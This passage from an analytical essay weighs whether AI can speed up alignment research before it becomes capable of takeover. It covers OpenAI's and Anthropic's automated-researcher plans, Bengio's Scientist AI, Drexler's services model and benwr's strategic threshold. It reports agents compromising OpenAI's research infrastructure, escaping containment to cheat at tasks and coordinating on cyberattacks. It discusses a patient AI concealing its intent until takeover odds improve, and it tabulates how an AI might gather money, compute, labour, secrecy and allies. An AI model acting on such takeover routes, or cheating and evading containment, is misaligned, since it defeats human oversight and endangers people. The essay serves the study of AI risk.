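Christiano applies the argument to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons for pessimism, he thought AI would fairly soon be generating ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes. He expected it to do this in small ways well before it could double the pace of AI research, and by that point he expected it to be able to greatly speed up alignment research too.

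Christiano doesn't think "smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold. He expects AI to improve AI by doing the same sort of research and development that people do, and to get better at it gradually. He interprets Yudkowsky as expecting AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment. Christiano finds this order mostly unjustified.

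Christiano also answers the claim that great scientific projects need a planner that can overcome every obstacle. He expects early AI to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then do them within large collaborative projects, which will at first involve many humans. Such a project could build a fusion rocket without any single AI holding the whole plan. This is a good answer for the early part of the interval, but it gets weaker as AI replaces the project's managers, and Christiano himself expects these projects to become more automated over time.

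The argument assumes fairly gradual progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives Christiano's economic version of this premise, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI would then transform the economy for years before far surpassing people. Ngo offered a reason to expect gradual progress: people will do whatever AI can't do yet, so a single missing skill won't hold everything back until AI acquires it. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

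He also agrees with Yudkowsky that there probably won't be much time between weak AI and very strong AI, and that AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. And he admits that AI's help doesn't remove the problem, since if humans can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI would.

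### A takeover gets fewer attempts

An AI could be reliable enough for research well before it is reliable enough to take over, because failed attempts matter far less in research. Suppose that each of an AI's attempts at a proof has a one-in-ten chance of success. After thirty independent attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, and a proof checker can discard the failures with very little computation. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of taking over will probably fail, and the failed attempt may reveal its goals to its developers, who can then shut it down, study it and change how they train its successors. Banks, armies and security teams also close the gaps that an attacker has used.

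Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over covertly, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond. Christiano was writing about a company that uses AI to take power, but a misaligned AI would face the same governments.

This advantage has limits, because a patient AI can do its research well and wait until its chances of taking over are much better than one in ten. Christiano's partial answer is that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hide their abilities while they wait. But an AI could show all its abilities and still be waiting for a better chance. Research might also supply the means of takeover directly, as in Yudkowsky's protein scenario.

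### The automated alignment researcher

OpenAI announced the best-known strategy of this kind in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). Its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the researcher's work and align superintelligence step by step. To align the first automated researcher, OpenAI planned to use AI to help people evaluate work that was too difficult for them to evaluate alone, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

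The plan aims at human level because that should be an easier target than superintelligence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP", from the business term "minimum viable product", for a system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could align a superintelligence unaided could also build an alignment MVP, and would then have much faster help. People might also be able to build one if they could never align a superintelligence directly. Carlsmith acknowledges that the plan could still fail, because no amount of research at top human level might be enough.

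OpenAI's team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen sources that the team never got anything close to the promised share. Executives routinely turned down its requests for more computing power, and one source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But its history is weak evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher can work, because OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised.

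Leike now pursues the same strategy at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that the job is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as he and his colleagues are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He says they could read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field. By January 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of their research code. In an informal poll a couple of months earlier, the company's alignment managers were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team with AI can do the same work with 25% fewer people, AI multiplies each person's output by 1/0.75, or 1.33. With 10% fewer, the multiplier is 1.11. These answers suggest a gain far short of tenfold.

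OpenAI has also returned to the idea. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that the company's chief executive had set goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern-level goal. By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

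OpenAI now expects an automated researcher by March 2028 and hopes it will help solve alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, calls this the most urgent of OpenAI's three main aims. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but has put automated alignment research first, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development.

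There is some direct evidence that AI can do part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

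Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the AI, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. Every fault also already had benchmarks that could score a fix. Much of alignment research can't be scored this way, and its value depends on whether people can check it.

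### How long the interval might last

A simple model gives a feel for the timescale. It is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that, at today's pace, 24 months would pass between the first AI that greatly helps alignment research and the first that is takeover-capable. Suppose also that computing power stays fixed, and that research labour jumps to L times its present amount when the interval begins. If the speed of capability progress is L^a, then

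length of the interval = 24 / L^a months, and

labour available during it = 24 × L^(1 − a) months at today's rate.

An exponent a below 1 means that extra labour brings diminishing returns, for example because more researchers have to share the same computers. With ten times the labour and an exponent of 0.5, progress is 3.2 times as fast, which happens to match Greenblatt's central guess for a 10x AI. The 24-month gap then closes in 7.6 months.

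| Exponent a | Speed of capability progress | Length of the interval | Labour available, at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0x | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 7.6 months | 76 months |
| 0.7 | 5.0x | 4.8 months | 48 months |

Seventy-six months of labour in under eight months sounds generous, but labour is not the same as progress. If alignment research also gets ten times the labour and has the same exponent of 0.5, it too goes 3.2 times as fast, and the interval produces 24 months' worth of alignment progress. That is exactly what it would have produced without any help from AI. If alignment research has its own exponent b, the general formula is

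alignment progress = 24 × L^(b − a) months at today's pace.

When *a* is 0.5, an alignment exponent of 0.7 gives 38 months of progress, an exponent of 0.3 gives 15, and no speedup in alignment work gives 7.6. The plan therefore depends on alignment work speeding up at least as much as capability work. If it speeds up less, AI's help with research leaves people worse prepared than they would be without it.

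Opinions differ on whether alignment or capabilities work will gain more. Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), argues that most research that helps people point AI at a goal probably also helps them make it more capable, and that a real science of AI would increase AI's power far sooner than it would solve alignment. Pachocki accepts that the two are intertwined but is more hopeful. Training on human feedback, for example, made early AI assistants both more useful and more aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that have become more aligned as they became more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is evidence that alignment work benefits from general progress, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large enough.

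The model is optimistic in holding labour at ten times today's level throughout. If labour rose to a hundred times today's level halfway through the 24 months' worth of progress, the interval would last only five months. More computing power would shorten it further, but human decisions wouldn't speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same arithmetic, progress at 3.2 times the normal speed would leave people a little over five waking hours a day.

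In this model, a 12-month pause in capability work today would allow 12 months of alignment progress. The same pause during the interval, with ten times the labour and an exponent of 0.5, would allow 38 months of progress. This is why Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), suggests that people who can hold AI back for only a limited time might do best to wait until AI can help. He isn't sure that restraint is limited in this way, since an early pause might make later ones easier. He also thinks people are right to be suspicious of a plan to race ahead and slow down only when AI is close to being dangerous.

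### Too short or too confused to use

Some critics think there will be no meaningful period in which AI is useful for research but unable to take over. One post in *Against Muddling Through*, a series on the forum LessWrong, argues that no AI will be smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel. An AI that spends the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems will probably work out its own motives, and notice if they conflict with what its developers want. Even if some level of ability avoided this problem, the range would be narrow, and competing companies would quickly move past it.

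Greenblatt, whose ideas the series criticises, concedes part of this. He doesn't think that AI too weak to rebel could do all of the safety work, but he thinks developers could still get a lot of useful work out of it while restricting what it can do, even if it is misaligned and knows it. They could use that work to align systems just capable enough to take over the rest of the research, which might be much easier than aligning something wildly superhuman. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes the interval, when people are safe because AI can't overpower them, from the period after it, when they rely on AI to choose not to. On this view, people only need to make enough progress on alignment during the interval for the next systems to deserve that trust.

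Stopping at the right point would be difficult. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026) observes that AI capable of recursive self-improvement and an automated alignment researcher look like very similar stages of technology. The system that begins the period in which AI is useful for research but cannot yet take over could therefore also end it. Leike is optimistic but concedes that AI capabilities may improve much faster as AI does more of the research, and that there may be little time left to work out how to align superintelligence.

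Developers may also not know how much danger they are in. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with new restrictions. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. A company can evidently slow down one model without slowing its research much.

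Those who favour using the interval reply that its length isn't fixed. AI can help build better security and monitoring, which would extend the interval by making a takeover harder. Christiano adds that no single achievement has to be pivotal. Aligned AI can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the risks convincingly and by taking opportunities that a misaligned AI would have needed to grow. Carlsmith points out that the main alternatives, such as a long global pause or enhancing human researchers, would probably require even more restraint. He thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help now, though he worries that the idea will give companies an excuse for dangerous development.

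These are good reasons to use whatever interval there is, but they don't show that it will be long enough if AI development continues at full speed. Pachocki warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough, and he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants automated alignment research combined with slowdowns, voluntary at first, until developers share safety standards.

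## The view that research ability can be built without goals

Ngo and Christiano expect AI to become useful for research before it can take over, but on their account nobody controls how long the period between the two lasts. Other researchers want to deliberately separate research ability from the risk of takeover. They would build AI that far exceeds people at science but has no goals of its own, so that it would have no reason to take over however capable it became.

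Ngo's early AI scientist is safe because it is bad at strategy. An AI without goals, by contrast, might know a lot about strategy, since a system that predicts the world well will also predict elections and negotiations well. It would be safe only because it has no goals to pursue with that knowledge.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described superintelligence as a collection of services, in place of the usual picture of one mind pursuing its goals. He calls this model comprehensive AI services. He started from the systems AI developers build to perform tasks, such as translation or circuit design. As developers automate more tasks, the services together come to perform almost every human task at a superintelligent level, including developing new services. The collection as a whole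 then has general intelligence. It can supply agents, among other products, but progress doesn't depend on them.

Drexler separates learning from competence. The person who learns surgery also performs it, but developers of a translation system can leave the training process out of the system they release. He thinks AI could improve AI in the same way, with specialised tools each doing part of the research. The technology as a whole would improve ever faster without any system rewriting itself.

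Engineering design is a hard case for this model because it involves planning. Drexler concedes that an AI design system fits the classic template for a dangerous agent, and he proposes dividing up the job. For a fusion rocket, one service might turn the customer's wishes into a specification. Others would propose designs, simulate them and look for ways they could fail, and people would choose among the finalists. Each service would do a bounded job and stop. It could still know a great deal, just as a translator can draw on vast knowledge of the world and still only translate. Drexler also thinks collusion between such systems is fragile and easy for people to disrupt.

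This approach could cover a very broad range of research, including AI research itself. It gives up a single system that takes on an open-ended project and sees it through. Drexler thinks little would be lost, because he sees no compelling value in such an agent that services couldn't provide. But people can divide a job in advance only if they know its parts, and nobody can list the obstacles in the hard projects Barnett and Gillen describe. Some service would have to divide the work again after each surprise, and that service would look a lot like a planner. Drexler says the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging need further study.

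### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would keep a single general system and take away its goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but can do almost nothing.
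- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning. A classifier that reports honest odds lacks it, but gains a preference if its developers artificially give one class twice the weight of another.

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world to escape human control, so removing any one of these would prevent most disasters of this kind. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence and restricts both goals and the ability to act, in case one restriction fails. Its only action is to state probabilities. It also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.

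The design has two main parts. The world model generates theories that might explain the data, and weights each of them by

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | theory),

where L is the length of the theory in bits. Shorter theories start with more weight, and theories that fit the observations keep it. Ten extra bits cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to count heavily against any theory that contains a hidden agenda, because the agenda takes extra bits to write down and doesn't help to explain the data.

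The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

Suppose two theories about a drug fit the evidence equally well, but one gives a 90% chance of liver damage and the other gives none. The inference machine should answer 45%, the average. Ordinary training might settle on either theory and report 90% or zero with equal confidence. No computer can add up the predictions of every possible theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the sum, partly from examples that the world model simulates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and the rules can generate as many practice games as that network needs.

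Most of the available data is text written by people, who guess, lie and have goals of their own. Scientist AI would therefore record as a fact that someone made a claim, and treat the claim itself as a hypothesis. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society says the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but consider the theory very unlikely because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data. The aim is for the system to explain why people write what they do without learning to imitate them.

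The system would do research in a cycle with people. It holds several theories that fit the data and looks for the experiment whose result would best distinguish them. People run the experiment and add the result to the data. An experiment gives no information about which of two equally likely theories is right if both predict the same result, but it gives one bit, enough to settle the question, if they predict opposite results with certainty. To score an experiment, the system picks a theory, simulates the result that would occur if it were true, and calculates how much that result would change the weights given to the theories. Another network then learns to propose experiments that score well.

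Bengio and colleagues want to apply this to medicine and other sciences, and to AI safety, including whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. An untrustworthy agent given the same job might propose code with a back door that people couldn't find.

The design also has major drawbacks. Scientist AI cannot run its own experiments or learn as it goes, and its developers cannot reward it for getting things done, which is how AI companies now train agents for long tasks.

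### What LawZero has built so far

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit institute in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists to build Scientist AI. Its main result so far is a mathematical argument from July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for the Predictor, the part of the system that answers questions. For hard questions, an Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, controls which questions the Predictor receives and which answers are released. Its guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of harm too much.

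The central requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it may depend on what the Predictor's answers cause. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Its developers can record the effects of its answers and use them as data for a later version, but they can't choose between versions based on how the world turned out. Otherwise training might favour a predictor that made its forecasts come true.

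The safety case specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no algorithm for it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reported in August that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models, and that it might build a complete rival model later. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

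LawZero has also published experiments in which existing language models could often identify the exact sentence where researchers had tampered with their internal activity. This ability may help a model detect that it is in training, but the experiments are little evidence of whether Scientist AI would work. The best evidence that AI can do valuable science without being an agent still comes from narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

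### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a proposal that doesn't require a new kind of AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI by three properties that match its initials: high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building systems that combine all three at or above top human level, and wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead. A tool can be strong in two of the properties, as in these examples.

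| High in | Example | Research it could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality and intelligence | A Scientist AI | Propose theories and experiments in any field | Set the aims and act on the answers |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A robotic laboratory that only looks for battery materials | Run thousands of experiments in one field | Choose the problem and connect the results to other fields |
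| Autonomy and generality | An office assistant of modest ability | Collect data and keep records | Do the difficult thinking |

Aguirre thinks tools like these could transform medicine and speed up science, and that people could combine them into larger systems as long as humans kept control. His plan would give up AI that can replace human workers wholesale, which he believes the largest companies are racing to build. To enforce it, he proposes limits on computing power, strict legal liability for developers who combine all three properties, and lighter treatment for those who don't. He would allow more independent systems once people have worked out how to build and govern them safely.

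Aguirre's scheme is difficult to apply because autonomy depends on how people use a system as well as on how developers build it. The same model becomes more autonomous when its user gives it a longer task and stops checking its work. OpenAI's research agents are already general and capable, and the main limit on their autonomy is that people still have to step in during many longer tasks. A rule based on the scheme would have to cover what customers do with a model after its developer has sold it.

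### Experiments take planning and action

Research involves more than answering questions, because someone has to get the equipment working, notice when a result looks odd and change the plan. Most attempts to automate science therefore use agents. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity, describes existing AI scientist systems as sharing one basic loop, in which a language model reasons, acts, observes the result and repeats. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes similar systems connected to automated laboratories, where they design experiments, run them and repeat the cycle.

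Bengio and colleagues reply that choosing an informative experiment is a calculation, and that people or ordinary code can do the rest. In the 2026 design, the Scaffold could search databases and run simulations under written rules. The results would help the Predictor answer the current question but would never be used to reward it for affecting the world.

How much waiting for human approval slows research depends on the field. A drug trial can take years, so waiting a day for a person to approve the next step barely slows the work. But the Claude agents that worked on alignment faults in small models could try a new training method about every half hour, and having a person approve each attempt would have slowed them a lot. The delay would be worst in AI research, including the alignment research that Bengio most wants to make safe. Code could run the loop without human approval, but the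 system as a whole would then be an agent.

Drexler answers that people can guide and monitor fast AI research from outside the loop, and save their closest attention for applications that act in the world. That seems reasonable as long as people can still understand what the loop produces.

### A predictor can become an agent

Bengio and colleagues themselves explain how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks how to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again, so the user's question supplies the goal and the loop supplies the actions and memory. Scientist AI already has the intelligence, including a model of how people deceive and persuade each other, which it needs to predict their behavior. An agent built this way could be strong at strategy from the start. Yudkowsky made the same point to Ngo in 2021 about a planner that only answers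 hypothetical questions.

The technical reply is to use another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each question and answer and blocks any that are too likely to cause harm. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. It would also consider many interpretations of its safety rules, so it could block a plan that is harmful under only some plausible ones. This would help a company that wants protection, but it wouldn't stop someone who stole the model and removed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that security and law have to deal with that.

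LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the institute is now researching more capable agents built on top of the Predictor, and acknowledges that the safety case does not cover them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version in which the Scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Its advantage over today's agents is that the goal would be written where an auditor can read it. That would make a hidden goal less likely, though people could still write down a bad one.

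Even a predictor that only answers questions can influence events. Suppose that publishing a 90% chance that a bank will fail would make depositors withdraw enough money to raise the chance to 90%, while publishing a 5% chance would keep it at 5%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the choice between them affects whether the bank fails. In the 2026 design, the Scaffold makes this choice by a published rule, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a related solution, in which a search procedure outside the network settles on a set of answers and the network is responsible only for accuracy. Both solutions keep the choice out of the trained network because a hidden preference there could affect it.

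### Agents may outcompete tools

A company whose AI works unaided may beat one whose staff approve every step, and Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours more autonomous AI. Drexler is less worried about the most important decisions, because he thinks competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic ones. This is plausible for large, slow choices, since a board that gets a ranked list of options from AI within minutes loses little by taking a day to decide. He also expects superintelligent services to exist before powerful self-modifying agents do, so the world would already have strong defences when such agents appeared.

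Drexler's argument is weaker for the thousands of small decisions in any project, which companies are now handing over to AI. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from an initial idea to a finished paper without human help. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a 2025 workshop. Drexler could still say that many such agents do bounded jobs for people, as his model predicts, but developers evidently see more value in agents than he did in 2019.

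LawZero's decision to start with a guardrail makes sense because a guardrail is useful even if agents dominate the market, and more agents might mean more buyers. Aguirre argues that governments should change the terms of the competition. He thinks they could enforce limits because only a few companies make the specialised chips, but he admits the political will is missing.

### Whether training brings goals back

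Bengio thinks current methods give AI unwanted goals by training it to imitate people, who have goals, and by rewarding it for results. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from the months before September 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat at tasks and coordinated on things nobody had asked for, such as cyberattacks. Scientist AI would avoid both kinds of training, but that may not be enough if MIRI is right that hard research requires a planner.

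The 2026 safety case answers with a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors that score about equally well on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

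They offer this number only as an illustration. It assumes that the errors are independent, which a sceptic would deny because a single hidden goal could cause all 10,000 at once. Even if predictors with such a goal are very rare before training, the argument works only if C is small. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because nothing in training rewards consequences, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. MIRI's view implies that this would be no accident, because if planning inside the network helps it answer hard questions, training for accuracy could favour planners without ever rewarding the consequences of their answers.

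Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small. The Explainer gives some protection, because a hidden plan would have to show up in the Explainer's stated reasons or make the predictions worse. But Bengio and colleagues admit that a network may encode beliefs it can't express in words.

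It is also unclear how good at research such a system would be. The accuracy results assume ever more data and computing power, and nobody has shown that training without rewards for results can produce a system that matches today's agents at research. A guardrail that works in 2027 would be evidence that the Predictor can judge harm, which is a much narrower skill than making discoveries.

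## The view that strategic ability is the threshold to watch

People worry about research ability mainly because of the power it might bring. Some writers therefore prefer to watch strategic ability, whether or not the AI is good at science. The most direct case for this is *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, which LessWrong writer benwr posted in early 2025. benwr asked when humanity would have "lost the game" to AI agents, meaning that people could no longer recover control.

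On this account, AGI, superintelligence and "transformative AI" are poor markers of that point, because the terms are meant to be neutral about which abilities matter. A system that beats the best humans at everything would beat them at strategy too, but it would also have many abilities that don't affect who controls the future. Some of those may be harder for AI to acquire than strategy, so anyone waiting for AGI might miss a dangerous system that came first.

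benwr proposes to watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Among people, the relevant skills belong to world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. benwr's list of them closely matches the usual parts of strategic ability: predicting individuals and groups, social skills such as delegation and coalition building, and gaining resources over years while adjusting the plan as the situation changes. It covers two of Bostrom's superpowers, strategizing and social manipulation, and leaves out hacking and technology research.

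benwr claims that existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, will come no sooner than agents with human-level strategic ability, and probably soon after them. People could then stay in control only if the agents' goals were compatible with human interests, or if people understood the agents' abilities well enough to enforce limits on them. Humanity would lose on the day someone built such an agent without either safeguard, even if nothing dramatic happened that day. From then on people would be "more like pawns than players", and once machines could do the physical work, people would probably lose the resources they need to survive.

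A later commenter proposed a third safeguard, taken from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which the agent knows it is uncertain what people want and so asks permission and defers to them. This seems to be more a way of achieving compatible goals than an alternative to them.

### A strategist can hire the rest

A strategically superhuman agent could be worse than people at many things. benwr's example is an AI that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube but can pay or persuade a person to do it. Similarly, presidents have missiles that few of them could design. A scale that averages over many tasks would therefore underrate such an agent, because it would count each missing skill as a weakness even where the agent could easily hire someone with that skill.

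A strategist can hire people only to do what humans can do, so it could not commission a molecular machine that no human knows how to design. This limit matters less as AI research services improve, because the strategist could rent those too.

The agents benwr fears most are "CEO-bots", "general-bots" and "president-bots", because those jobs would pit AI against the most capable human strategists. AI that rapidly improves AI is a less certain route to superhuman strategic ability. An AI trained in a very fast research loop would have to learn about people almost entirely from existing records, not from real-time interaction. benwr doesn't find it plausible that this would keep AI from reaching superhuman strategic ability, but allows that it might, given realistic resources.

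This view is compatible with either side of the argument about whether research ability comes first. If MIRI is right, AI will reach the strategic threshold at about the time it can do decisive science, so watching for one amounts to watching for the other. If Ngo is right, the strategic threshold comes later and roughly marks the end of the period when AI can do valuable research but can't take over.

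### Carlsmith's lower bar

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examined "APS" systems, which have advanced capability, plan as agents and are strategically aware. This older category is similar to benwr's but has a lower threshold.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can also qualify.

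Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo does this, but a thermostat doesn't. Nor does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it chose the words to advance some objective.

A system is strategically aware if the models it uses for planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo is not strategically aware because it models only the Go board.

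An AI could qualify as one of Carlsmith's APS systems through research alone. It would need only a human understanding of power, and it would have to beat the best individuals, whereas benwr's agent has to beat the best groups. An agent with superb scientific ability but ordinary strategic ability would therefore be an APS system without being strategically superhuman.

Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold, one that any dangerous system would have to meet, and accepted that some systems meeting it would pose little threat. He had yet to hear of a capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists. In 2021 he gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. He later raised the second estimate to more than 10%. The original figures imply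 about a one in thirteen chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible, because catastrophe also requires, among other things, that developers deploy misaligned systems and that people fail to stop them.

Human-level strategic ability is a lower bar than benwr's, so it gives more warning but also more false alarms. It also covers a case that benwr's could miss. The AI in Yudkowsky's story that orders proteins by post is superhuman at science but has only ordinary cunning. An agent like that might count as strategically superhuman only once its machines were working, too late for the warning to help. benwr's claim that the danger starts at human-level strategy handles this case better than the term "strategically superhuman" does. Human level is the safer threshold to watch for any system that is also a strong researcher.

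### What skill is worth without resources

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, the researcher Ozzie Gooen (2025) argues that people underrate AI's potential to automate high-level strategic thinking. But in a comment on benwr's post, he raised an awkward case for benwr's rule. Suppose he builds a small agent on his laptop, with no compatible goals and no enforced limits, and gives it a little money, and the agent achieves little. By benwr's rule, humanity has just lost, which is absurd.

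benwr replied that strategic action depends on circumstances. An AI sealed inside a perfect simulation, unable to affect anything outside it, has no strategic power at all. The laptop agent would be strategically superhuman only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups, and nobody needs precise limits on an agent that is obviously far worse than people. Gooen was still doubtful. He thought that even the most capable groups of people are not all that powerful without many resources, though he agreed that an AI with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

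How much money an agent starts with can matter a lot. An agent that doubled its money every year would need 20 years to reach $10 billion if it began with $10,000, but only one year if its owner put it in charge of $5 billion. Theft or a rich patron could greatly shorten the 20 years, but each adds a step at which someone might notice.

Carlsmith discusses many such steps because he thinks going from seeking power to getting it is far from trivial. He also points out that an AI that beats the best individuals, even by a wide margin, may still lose to the best organisations equipped with the best technology, including AI that works for them.

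| What an AI might need | How it might get it | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Investing, selling services, stealing, winning over rich people | A poor starting position, and competitors |
| Computing power | Buying, renting or hacking | High demand, and chip factories that cost billions |
| Human labour | Pay, promises, persuasion or threats | Lack of money or influence |
| Secrecy | Shell companies, or posing as a person | Monitoring, and the size of laboratories and factories |
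| Physical reach | Automated factories, laboratories and weapons | Equipment that still needs people to run it |
| Allies | Copies of itself, or other AI systems | Rival AI systems with different aims |

benwr's reply rescues the definition at a price. "Strategically superhuman" now describes an agent together with its bank account and its access, which makes it nearly the same as "takeover-capable". That is inconvenient for a laboratory that wants to test a model once, before release. It does have a practical advantage, though, because people can withhold money and access even when they can't make a model less skilled.

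### A human standard that keeps rising

People will use AI too, so it is unclear whether "better than the best groups of humans" should mean better than people with AI tools. A commenter on the post saw a problem either way. If the standard includes people with AI tools, it rises as AI improves, and AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever passing it. If the standard is people as they are now, passing it wouldn't mean that humanity had lost, because the agent's actual opponents would be better equipped.

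benwr accepted the moving standard. Human strategic capacity changes anyway, as it did when someone invented crowdfunding and strangers could suddenly coordinate in a new way. The commenter answered that people might then stay safe by keeping the standard ahead of AI. benwr agreed that this was possible in principle but didn't place much hope in it, because AI systems could adopt most of the tools that strengthen people. The exceptions would be changes to people themselves, such as brain implants or genetic enhancement. This reply underrates access, since a government that keeps its satellites and its best models from foreign rivals can try to keep them from an AI as well.

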